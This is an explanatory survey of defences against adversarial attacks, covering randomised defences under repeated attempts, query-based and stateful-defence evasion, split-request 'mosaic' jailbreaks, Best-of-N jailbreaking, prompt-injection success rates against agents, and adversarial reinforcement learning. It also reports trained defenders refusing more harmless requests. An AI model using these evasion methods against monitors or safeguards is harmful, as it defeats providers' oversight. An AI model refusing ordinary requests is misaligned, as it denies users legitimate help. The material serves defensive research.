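A hidden random choice helps a defender who faces a single attack, but many attackers can try again after a failure. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) cites evidence that malware authors upload their programs to public scanning sites and keep modifying them until no scanner flags them. Such an attacker may learn from each failed attempt and may need to succeed only once.

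### Repeating one attack

Suppose a randomised defence makes a fresh draw for every input and handles a given input correctly with probability $p$. If the attacker submits that input $N$ times, the defence gets it right every time with probability $p^N$. With $p=0.99$ and 100 tries, that is about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "nag factor", after children who nag their parents into giving in. The attacker only has to notice when a try works, and doesn't need to search for anything or see inside the defence.

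A defender that makes one random draw and keeps it always gives the same answer to the same input. It is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p$ and wrong on all of them with probability $1-p$. A test with one try per input can't distinguish this defender from one that redraws on every try, because both have the same expected accuracy.

Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They generated labels for 100,000 noisy copies of each test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and grouped the labels into votes of $n$ copies. They compared a random version, which used new noise for each prediction, with a fixed version, which reused the same noise. As the number of tries grew, the random version's accuracy fell while the fixed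 version's stayed level. The fixed version did better for every $n$ they tried, including 100, the number in the original defence. Because these were ordinary test images, the attacker gained from repetition alone.

Voting over more noisy copies helps because the result varies less. If each copy gets the right label 60% of the time, a vote of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. But the chance that this defence is right on all of 100 tries is only about 13%.

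Because $p$ differs between inputs, the average accuracy on one try doesn't determine the accuracy after many. Suppose a random defence is right 55% of the time. Its accuracy stays at 55% after five tries if it always gets the same images right, but falls to about 5% if it has a 55% chance of getting each image right on each independent try.

### How much randomness adds

An attacker who learns a fixed draw can tailor an input to it, so Lucas and colleagues ran white-box attacks on fixed and random versions of three defences. For smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each vote had at least five copies. For a defence that refines images with an energy-based model (a network that scores how much an input resembles its training data), they were nearly identical in robustness.

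The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. Here randomness made a difference:

| Noise patterns | Images still classified correctly under attack |
|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

Using three noise patterns in turn gave the same result as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning, but the error rate was nearly three times as high with one fixed pattern as with fresh noise (33% against 12%). The fixed version also loses smoothing's mathematical guarantee if the attacker knows the noise.

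Fresh noise doesn't stop an attacker from optimising. Instead of attacking one draw $r$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that does well on average over many:

$$\max_\delta\ \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(f(x+\delta;r_j),y\big),$$

where $L$ is the defender's loss on the true label $y$. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. It finds inputs with a low $p$, and repetition then does the rest. Lucas and colleagues recount how researchers defeated an earlier defence, based on random changes to the image, by including the same changes in the attack.

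Randomised defences are also hard to measure. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, counted an altered image as a success after a single wrong answer, so it could keep an image that had fooled the defence by luck. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) evaluates each candidate image 20 times and keeps the one the defence classifies least accurately, which makes the attack about as strong as one that averages over random draws. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) finds that results from a single draw can be highly unstable, even when the attack averaged over 20. It also rechecked images from an earlier attack and found that the defence did substantially better than first reported.

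A randomised defence has different accuracies for a single draw, for the majority vote of 50 draws, and for being right on every draw, so researchers should state which one they measured. The measured accuracy also holds only for the attacks tested. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure classified 0.0% of images correctly under a later attack, which makes broad, natural-looking changes instead of keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit.

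### When to make a new draw

A small example shows when fresh draws are better than a held one. (Its figures are original arithmetic, not published results.) Suppose a defence has 100 equally likely hidden configurations, and each is open to exactly one attack, a different one in each case. The attacker has 50 tries, and can either search through different attacks or repeat one:

| | Fresh draw for every try | One held draw |
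|---|---|---|
| 50 different attacks | 39.5% | 50% |
| One attack, 50 times | 39.5% | 1% |

If the defence draws a new configuration for each attempt, every attempt has a 1% chance of success, so the attacker succeeds at least once in 50 attempts with probability $1-0.99^{50}=39.5\%$, whichever attacks it chooses. If the defence keeps the same configuration throughout, 50 different attacks cover half the configurations and succeed with probability 50%, while repeating one attack covers only one configuration and succeeds with probability 1%.

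Most attackers are somewhere in between. Suppose the attacker knows $M$ different attacks, the defence has $K$ configurations, and the attacker has at least $M$ tries. If the only concern is whether the attacker ever succeeds, the defender should hold its draw when

$$\frac MK<1-\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)^N.$$

With 100 configurations and 50 tries, this means keeping the same draw if the attacker has 39 or fewer attacks and redrawing if the attacker has 40 or more.

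Redrawing the defence is more worthwhile when every successful attack does further damage, because an attacker who finds the attack that works against a fixed draw can keep using it. Over 1,000 tries, an attacker who goes through the 100 possible attacks until one works and then repeats it can expect about 950 successes, compared with 10 if the defence is redrawn before each try. A shop that loses a little with each fraud therefore has more reason to redraw than the owner of a secret that can leak only once.

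The defender should also redraw sooner if its responses reveal more than success or failure. If each response lets the attacker rule out half the remaining configurations, the attacker can identify the draw after seven responses. A sensible rule is therefore to keep a draw while the attacker is only repeating attempts, but to replace it before the attacker could have identified it.

A defender can sometimes get both benefits by computing the draw from the input and a secret key. Repeating an input then always gives the same draw, while a new input gets a new one. In the example, repeating one attack succeeds 1% of the time and searching succeeds 39.5% of the time. But an attacker who can change something irrelevant, such as one pixel or a space, gets a new draw for the same attack, so this method needs a way to treat near-copies as the same input.

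### Mixtures of classifiers

The strongest argument for randomness comes from game theory. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a line. Half the data points are at 0 and belong to class −1. The other half belong to class +1 and are split evenly between positions −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1.

One classifier assigns class +1 to everything left of $-\tfrac12$, and another assigns it to everything right of $\tfrac12$. Each misclassifies a quarter of the data without an attacker and all of it with one. If the defender picks one by coin toss, the attacker can still fool both on every class +1 point. But the attacker has to guess which way to move a point at 0 and is wrong half the time, so the error rate falls to $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$.

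This advantage applies to a single try. If the attacker can try a point at 0 twice, it succeeds with probability ¾ when the defence makes a new toss for each try. When the defence keeps the same toss for both tries, the attacker is certain to succeed if it tries both directions, but has only an even chance if it repeats one. So it again matters whether the attacker searches.

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that incurs a small penalty for changing an input, for instance because each change uses up queries or risks detection. It proves that there is no equilibrium if both sides are deterministic, and that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the paper's mixture classified 55% of images correctly under an attack designed for that defence, compared with 42% for adversarial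 training, which trains a classifier on altered images. Meunier and colleagues remove the penalty and prove that when both sides randomise, neither loses by committing to its probabilities first, as in von Neumann's theorem.

These theorems show that good mixtures exist, but not that a training method finds them. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, argue that the usual averaging attack can fail against a mixture even when a successful attack exists. Using an attack designed for mixtures, they found that randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained classifier. Their result casts doubt on the measured gains of such ensembles, but doesn't contradict the theorems.

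A mixture also gains little if its members share weaknesses. Yang and Chen trained 100 decision trees to recognise spam from 57 features and found that nine features appeared in at least 80 of the trees. A spammer who changes those features may fool whichever trees are drawn. Yang and Chen therefore penalise overused features during training, then draw a random subset of trees for each use. In a three-tree example, a spammer has to change one feature to fool one known tree, two to fool a majority of all three, and three to fool a selected pair that must both agree. Requiring both trees to agree also makes the filter stricter, so randomness doesn't explain the whole increase from two changes to three.

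### Noise against query-based attacks

An attacker without access to a network's weights can estimate how to change an input by querying the network at nearby points. It compares the score at $x$ with the score at $x+\mu u$, where $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is the size of the step, and then moves in the directions that help. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add random noise of size $\nu$ to every query, so that the attacker sees

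$$f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2)\approx\mu\,g\cdot u+\nu\,g\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the score, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the defender's draws. The attacker wants to know the first term, and the second is noise.

In this approximation, the noise is typically $\sqrt2\,\nu/\mu$ times the size of the useful term. Averaging $M$ pairs of queries divides the noise by $\sqrt M$, so the attacker needs about $2(\nu/\mu)^2$ pairs to reduce it to the size of the useful term. With $\nu=0.02$ and $\mu=0.001$, that is 800 pairs. With steps of $\mu=0.01$, the attacker needs only 8, although larger steps give a rougher estimate of the slope. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that a little noise could neutralise most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues criticise earlier work for overlooking larger steps and so overestimating the effect of small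 noise.

Qin and colleagues tested averaging on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of NES, an attack that estimates slopes, rose from 51.6% to 65.8% when it averaged ten times and its query limit was raised from 10,000 to 100,000. Averaging also raised the success rate of Square, an attack that searches at random, from 69.9% to 87.9%, even with the limit kept at 10,000. On ImageNet, averaging without a higher limit slightly reduced NES's success because it left fewer queries for making progress.

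They then let the attackers tune both the step and the averaging. The results for one CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel and at most 10,000 queries, were:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | NES success rate | Square success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99% | 98% |
| Noise | 93.6% | 95% | 88.4% |
| Larger noise, after further training on noisy images | 92.4% | 48.4% | 62.2% |
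| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19.3% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial training and larger noise | 87.4% | 15.8% | 27.0% |

Noise by itself slowed both attacks but rarely stopped them. Successful NES attacks needed about 840 queries on average instead of 470, and successful Square attacks needed about 760 instead of 140. Noise was much more useful when added to adversarial training, where it almost halved Square's success while lowering accuracy by two points.

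Qin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the attacker's error that stays above zero however much the attacker averages. They infer that averaging has limited value, but a good attacker's error might be far below the bound. The defence also doesn't cover attackers who prepare on a substitute network, where the defender can't add noise.

### Exact results for adaptive queries

In the simpler setting of data streams, computer scientists have worked out how quickly hidden randomness stops protecting a program from an attacker. The program reads a long sequence of items and keeps a small random summary, called a sketch, which it uses to answer questions about the whole stream. The attacker sees the answers and uses them to choose the next items, but never sees the program's random draws.

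One basic sketch assigns each kind of item a secret sign, $s_i=\pm1$, and stores only the total $Z=\sum_i s_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the number of items of kind $i$. Averaged over the possible signs, $Z^2$ equals $\sum_i x_i^2$, a standard measure of how concentrated the stream is, so the sketch returns $Z^2$ as its estimate. But an attacker who can add and remove items can learn which kinds share a sign. If the attacker submits one item of kind 1 and one of kind 2, the sketch returns 4 if their signs match and 0 if they differ. With 100 kinds, the attacker needs 99 of these tests to compare kind 1 with all the others. If 50 kinds share a sign, the attacker can then submit one item of each, and the sketch will return 2,500 when the true answer is 50.

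Practical sketches combine many such totals, which makes the signs harder to find. But Hardt and Woodruff (2013) prove in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* that an attacker can still make any linear sketch badly misestimate the size of its input with a polynomial number of queries, unless the sketch is nearly as large as the data it summarises.

A defender can get round this result by revealing less. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, run several independent copies of a sketch on the same stream. The program checks one copy privately and repeats its last published answer until that answer is too far from the copy's estimate. It then publishes a new answer from that copy and switches to the next one. Until a copy's first answer is published, the attacker has seen only answers based on other copies,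 so the items it adds to the stream can't depend on the new copy's random draws.

This defence needs one copy of the program for each change in the program's answer, not for each query. Suppose the correct answer only grows, from 1 to a million, and the program has to stay within about 10% of it. The program then changes its answer about 145 times, since $1.1^{145}\approx10^6$, so about 145 copies are enough even if the attacker makes millions of queries.

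*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of copies to roughly the square root of the number of changes, about 12 in this example before constants and logarithmic factors. The program publishes a noisy median of the copies' answers. The noise makes the result differentially private, which means that changing one copy's random draws would barely alter the probability of any published answer. The attacker therefore learns little about any one copy, and the program can use all of them again. Fewer copies are needed because the privacy loss over many answers grows roughly with the square root of their number.

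These guarantees assume that each copy is reliable on any stream fixed in advance. Image classifiers don't meet this assumption, because an image altered to fool one network often fools another. The guarantees also require that the correct answer rarely changes, but a language model has to produce something new for almost every request. The method suits a narrower component, such as a monitor that raises an alarm a few times a month, provided each copy works well against attacks fixed in advance.

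### Limiting and linking queries

Many providers no longer return full output scores, which slope-estimating attacks normally use. But other attacks need only the final label, and an attacker can usually tell from the text whether a jailbreak worked. Limiting how often each user can send queries slows attacks down. An attack that needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days at 100 queries a day, but an attacker with 100 accounts can finish it in one day.

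An attacker's search produces many similar queries, so a provider can store past queries and flag a user whose new ones resemble them. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the queries out, which forces the provider to keep and compare a long history. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) used early queries to work out what such systems flagged, then kept later queries different enough to pass. This raised the success rates of several attacks from near zero to near 100%.

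Making evasion harder can also make later attacks harder to spot. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue that randomised ensembles and very strict classifiers both reveal too much to an attacker who probes them. An attacker who gets past a strict classifier has learned in detail what legitimate traffic looks like and can imitate it. They propose leaving some informative features out of the deployed classifier. This makes the classifier easier to evade, but the attacker learns less about legitimate traffic, so its attacks are easier to detect afterwards.

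A defender could also give the attacker false feedback. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who disguises a harmful request by combining several techniques, and a defender who can cover only a limited number of pairs of request and disguise. Choosing three of 20 techniques gives 1,140 possible disguises. If there are ten equally likely harmful requests and the defender can cover five pairs, the attacker wins over 99.9% of the time in the basic model. If the defender can lure the attacker to one disguise with harmless but plausible answers, it can cover five of the ten requests in that disguise, and the attacker's success rate falls to 50%.

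The improvement depends entirely on the attacker believing the false answers. An attacker who can check them, for example by running the code it received, won't be misled for long. The defender also has to avoid giving misleading answers to honest users.

### Requests split into harmless parts

An attacker can spread one harmful request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, call this a mosaic attack. They model it as a game in which the attacker knows its goal and the defender sees only the messages. The defender can answer or refuse each message. They score safety and helpfulness separately because a defender that always refuses is completely safe but doesn't help users.

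Some messages are useful to answer in one conversation but supply the last piece of something harmful in another. A defender that sees only the latest message can't distinguish the two cases, so it must either sometimes help the attacker or never answer such messages. La Malfa and colleagues prove that reading any fixed number of recent messages isn't enough in general, because the attacker can place the revealing part just before them.

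Their solution is a "watchman", a running summary of whatever matters for safety, updated after each message. If a harmful whole has $m$ parts, an exact watchman may have to distinguish every subset of them, which takes $2^m$ states. It can record any subset with $m$ yes-or-no entries, so 30 parts give about a billion states but need only 30 bits. Working out which parts belong together can be much harder. The defender may have to test exponentially many combinations if it has only an unstructured test of whether a given combination is harmful.

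Real watchmen will make mistakes. If a watchman wrongly passes an unsafe message at most 1% of the time, the chance of failure over a 20-message conversation could be as high as 20%. Even a perfect watchman works only if every conversation in which an honest user needs an answer is safe to answer. If a chemistry student and a poisoner send the same messages, a watchman can't tell them apart, however much it remembers. An attacker can also split the parts among several accounts, so the provider would have to link those accounts before a watchman could help.

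La Malfa and colleagues also trained attackers and defenders on three open-weight language models. An attack usually ran to three messages. On 100 harmful goals held out from training, the success rates were:

| Model | Untrained attacker and defender | Trained attacker, untrained defender | Untrained attacker, trained defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17.0% | 29.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 63.0% | 74.3% | 48.5% |
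| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5% | 17.3% | 4.6% |

The last column shows progress against an untrained attacker, so it is weak evidence of progress against an attacker that adapts to the new defender. The trained defenders also refused more harmless requests. On a separate benchmark, Gemma's refusal rate for such requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%, and Qwen's from 1.4% to 6.7%.

### Repeated attempts on deployed models

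Developers now sometimes report how attack success grows with the number of attempts. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic reported these success rates for prompt injections:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if every case were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The last column is calculated from the first row as $1-p^N$, where $p=0.953$. The measured rates rise more slowly because some cases are much harder to attack than others. Attacks succeeded in under 5% of cases after one attempt but in most cases after 100, and the single-attempt rate alone was not enough to calculate the rate for 100.

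Results also depend on what the agent is doing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes tests with an adaptive automated attacker. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. The safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

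In earlier work, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent language models many random variations of the same harmful request. With 10,000 variations per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. Success rose with the number of samples roughly as a power law, so they could predict the success rate for many more samples from a few hundred. The attack needed no feedback beyond knowing which answers were harmful.

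An attacker can also make many attempts on a web-reading agent at once, through different users' sessions. If an attacker plants text on a page that 10,000 agents visit, and one agent in a thousand follows it, the attacker can expect ten successes without sending any queries. Limits on each account don't prevent this. The provider would have to detect the same text, or the same unusual action, across different users' sessions.

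## Training against one learned opponent

Noise, fresh draws and query limits make a policy's weaknesses harder to find, but the weaknesses are still there. To remove them, developers can train an opponent to beat the defender, then train the defender to beat that opponent. Let $V(\pi_d,\pi_a)$ be the defender's expected total reward when it follows $\pi_d$ and the opponent follows $\pi_a$. The aim is to reach

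$$\max_{\pi_d}\min_{\pi_a}V(\pi_d,\pi_a),$$

the best reward the defender can secure against an opponent who knows its policy. Nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly for large networks. Training uses a learned opponent instead, so the defender only learns to resist the attacks that this opponent finds.

### The training loop

1. Start with a defender, either untrained or already good at its task.
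2. Freeze the defender and train the opponent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the defender does badly.
3. Freeze the opponent and train the defender against it, usually with some ordinary practice mixed in.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the computing budget runs out or neither side improves.
5. Freeze the final defender and train a new opponent against it, as a test.

Designers have to decide how strong the opponent should be. A weak opponent misses flaws, while one that can do almost anything may prevent a policy early in training from earning any reward to learn from. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) sets the opponent's strength with a single number $\epsilon$, the probability that the opponent controls the other player at each step. Otherwise, that player follows its usual policy.

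Designers also choose how much each side learns before the other's turn, and what share of the defender's practice is ordinary. Too much practice against an attacker can make the defender worse at its normal task. At first, KataGo's developer cautiously started only 0.08% of the program's practice games from attack positions. Tseng and colleagues, who cared more about robustness, had their version of KataGo play 18% of its practice games against an attacker.

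### Retraining in circles

The loop can fail even in matching pennies, where the adversary wins if the coins match. If the defender always shows heads, the adversary learns to show heads, so the defender learns to show tails. The adversary then learns to show tails, and the defender goes back to heads. Each retrained defender wins every game against the adversary it trained on and loses every game against the next one. Neither side reaches the equilibrium of showing heads half the time.

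*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this game to show that repeated retraining doesn't always converge. It adds that beating the latest opponent doesn't make a policy stronger overall. A new defender may beat the attacker that beat its predecessor, but lose to an older attacker that the predecessor could beat.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning in 2017 for robots trained in simulation. A policy that works in simulation can fail on a real robot whose mass or friction is slightly different. In their method, an opponent acts directly on the simulated environment, for example by pushing the robot, while the robot learns to do its task anyway. Both players see the true state of the environment.

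Pinto's team found that learning alongside an opponent can improve both a robot's ordinary performance and its robustness to changes in mass or friction, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The opponent here is a training aid, and coping with a heavier body or a slippery floor doesn't show that a policy can cope with an attacker who studies it and adapts.

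### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang's team studied an adversary that changes the policy's observations but not the environment. Earlier researchers had tried adding altered observations to a policy's training data, with poor results. In the Atari game Pong, where the best possible score is 21, one attempt raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5.

In a state-adversarial decision process, the environment is in a true state $s$, and the adversary picks a false state $\nu(s)$ from a set $B(s)$ of permitted alternatives. The defender sees the false state and chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$, but the environment's next state depends on the true state and the action. For example, a car may receive a wrong satellite position, but whether it hits a wall depends on its true position.

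In an ordinary decision process with a visible state, some deterministic policy is optimal from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither part of this holds once an adversary can alter the observations. A smaller example than theirs shows why. Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and the adversary can make either look like the other. The defender acts once. Action A earns 1 in state X, action B earns 1 in state Y, and anything else earns nothing. If the defender takes A with probability $a$ when it sees X and $b$ when it sees Y, the adversary can hold its expected reward down to

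$$\min(a,b)\ \text{ in state X},\qquad 1-\max(a,b)\ \text{ in state Y}.$$

| Policy | Worst case in X | Worst case in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | ½ | ½ |

A policy that was optimal from every state would have to earn 1 in both states, but the two worst cases can't add up to more than 1. No deterministic policy can match the coin toss in both states. A developer therefore has to decide which states matter most, for example by weighting them by how often they occur.

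Zhang's team also prove a limit on the damage. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the policy's value from state $s$ without an attack and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ its value under the worst adversary. Then

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\le\alpha\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of the reward, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, measures how much the action probabilities change when the defender sees $\hat s$ instead of $s$. If the policy acts nearly the same on true and false observations, the adversary can't do much harm.

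The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, while the difference in value can never exceed 200, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1%. It is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang's team added a penalty to PPO and other standard algorithms that discourages the policy from changing its action probabilities between nearby observations.

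### Training with a learned optimal adversary

A policy can respond smoothly to its observations and still perform badly when those observations are false. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), by largely the same team, returns to the alternating loop with a stronger opponent, in a method called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries).

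Against a frozen defender without memory, the adversary again faces a one-player problem. It sees the true state, chooses the false state that the defender sees, and receives the negative of the defender's reward. Solving this problem exactly would in theory give the worst possible adversary, but a neural network only approximates it. On ordinarily trained robots, this learned attack did more damage than five other attacks. It made two of the robots run backwards, while a strong earlier attack only made them stop.

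If the adversary is frozen instead, the defender's problem becomes partially observable, because each observation is only a clue to the true state. The best policy for such a problem generally depends on the whole history. For example, a robot that remembers where it was and how it moved can notice that a false reading doesn't fit, even if the reading would be convincing on its own.

Zhang and colleagues show this in a small grid with a goal worth 1 and traps worth −1 each. Without an attack, a memoryless policy easily reaches the goal. An adversary that shifts the observed position by one cell can make the same policy hit a trap repeatedly. A controller with eight memory states, computed for that adversary, got close to a perfect score. An adversary that could retrain against the controller might do better.

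The researchers then trained four simulated robots. An attacker could change each number in a robot's observation by a small fixed amount. For every method they trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives the average reward without an attack, followed by the lowest average under six kinds of attack:

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
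| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| PPO with consistency penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

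The combination in the last row had the best worst-case result on all four robots. Memory did little for policies trained without an adversary, but it improved ATLA's worst case every time. Without memory, ATLA did worse under attack than the consistency penalty alone on all four robots, although the paper's text claims an advantage on Hopper and Walker2d. The gap was largest on Ant, whose observations contain 111 numbers, compared with 11 or 17 for the other robots.

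These results are five years old. The test was thorough for its time, with hundreds of separate adversaries for each policy, but some of the averages vary a lot between runs. For HalfCheetah under ATLA without memory, the standard deviation was 2,097 on a mean of 2,170. Memory may also have helped by making the attacker's task harder, since an adversary that sees only the robot's state can't tell what the robot remembers.

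### A fast attacker and a slow defender

Letting the adversary learn much faster than the defender can stop the circling in matching pennies. Suppose the defender shows heads 60% of the time. The adversary switches immediately to heads, its best response, while the defender lowers its probability of heads by only one percentage point. The defender keeps lowering it until it reaches about 50%, where the adversary's best response switches to tails. From then on, the defender stays within a point or so of the equilibrium, and the adversary can win at most about 0.02 pennies per round.

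Liu and colleagues call this timescale separation. In one version of their algorithm, the opponent trains all the way to a best response before each small update to the defender. In a cheaper version, both sides update once per round, but the opponent takes much larger steps. The researchers measure a policy by its worst-case loss, $\ell(\pi_d)=-\min_{\pi_a}V(\pi_d,\pi_a)$, where the opponent may have only the partial control described earlier. They prove that, after enough rounds $T$,

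$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\pi_d^t)\le\min_{\pi_d}\ell(\pi_d)+\delta.$$

Here $\pi_d^t$ is the defender's policy in round $t$, and $\delta$ is the permitted shortfall. The required number of rounds grows polynomially with $1/\delta$ and with the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee covers the average over training, and the last policy could be worse than average, so Liu's algorithm outputs a policy drawn at random from the whole run.

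The version that takes less computation may need the opponent to learn much faster than the defender. The defender's step size scales as $\delta^8$ and the opponent's as $\delta^4$, so for $\delta=0.1$, ignoring constants, the opponent's steps are 10,000 times larger.

The proof assumes that both players see the state and that each policy is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so it doesn't cover neural networks. It also needs a bounded "mismatch coefficient", which compares how often play visits each state with how often play starts there. A Go game always starts from an empty board, so the coefficient would be infinite and the theorem would give no guarantee.

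Liu's experiments went beyond these conditions. They used Kuhn poker, a small card game with hidden cards, and RoboSumo, in which simulated robots wrestle. In poker, training the opponent to a full best response gave the lowest exploitability, and an opponent that learned fast enough came close. In RoboSumo, the defender's score kept rising and falling when both sides learned at the same speed. When the researchers trained new attackers against the finished policies, the attackers did worst against the policy trained at two speeds. The other policies included ones trained by self-play and by fictitious play, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour.

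### PATROL

Guo and colleagues try to find an equilibrium directly. Their method, PATROL, trains several pairs of policies at once, with one policy for each side of the game (their main experiments used two pairs). In each round:

1. For each defender, find the opponent in the pool that does best against it.
2. Update the defender against that opponent with PPO.
3. Update each opponent in the same way against its strongest defender.
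4. Update a network that estimates each side's future reward.

At the end, all the policies play each other, and the program keeps the strongest one for each side.

Guo's team state a theorem that the resulting pair is close to an equilibrium, even when the reward is a complicated function of the policies. The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which both players see the state and move at the same time, so it doesn't cover turn-based games such as Go. It also requires a smooth reward function and small enough learning steps.

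One step of the proof looks doubtful. Guo's team derive an inequality for two successive policies in training, then apply it to the gap between the current policy and the equilibrium. Applying it there would be valid if the reward were concave in the first player's policy, but the theorem is meant to cover rewards that aren't. It therefore seems safer to rely on the experiments than on the proof.

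PATROL found the known equilibrium in all seven small games that Guo's team tried, including matching pennies. Versions of self-play and fictitious play converged in at most 5 of 14 cases (seven games with two players each). The researchers then tested PATROL on StarCraft II, a strategy video game, and five simulated sports, where nobody knows the equilibrium. New attackers generally won less often against PATROL's policies than against self-play policies, though the difference was unclear for wrestling ant robots. The attackers also did no better on average than the opponents PATROL had produced during training.

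A policy close to equilibrium can still lose most of its games if the game favors the other side. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's policy for the first player won 24% of games against its training partner.

### Attacks by neutral agents

A defender trained for a two-player contest may meet a third party. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains "neutral" agents that take no direct part in the defender's task, such as other cars on a road or bystanders in a StarCraft battle. These agents receive a reward when the defenders suffer damage or delays. They see only part of the environment, so a network with memory estimates the reward from what they can see. The attack cut the defenders' winning rate by 87–96% on four StarCraft maps, by 80% on a simulated motorway and by 40% at a junction.

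The paper claims that existing defences fail, but its own results are more mixed:

| Defence | Wins under attack | Wins without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a hard StarCraft map | 0% | 95% |
| Retraining against three fixed attackers, same map | 80% | 35% |
| PATROL, on a simple map | 82% | 98% |
| PATROL, after the attackers retrained at a different density | 38% | 98% |

Retraining worked against the attackers the defender had practised on, but it ruined ordinary play. PATROL performed well until Peng and colleagues changed the density of attackers and retrained them. This result is consistent with PATROL's theorem, which covers a single opponent in a zero-sum game, but it shows how easily a real attacker could violate those conditions. A car's designer, for example, can't assume that every other driver is either competing with the car or avoiding it.

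### The Go experiments

Go should suit this kind of training. Programs play far better than people, each turn offers a limited set of moves, and robustness doesn't conflict with playing well. The original attack on KataGo also followed a pattern that people can learn to recognise. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones, then captures the ring while KataGo still rates it as safe.

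Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against these cyclic attacks, using attackers with grey-box access. They wanted a program that avoids blunders a human would avoid, that takes a lot of compute to train an attacker against, and that can overcome a weakness by searching longer. They measured search in visits, the number of search steps KataGo takes before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

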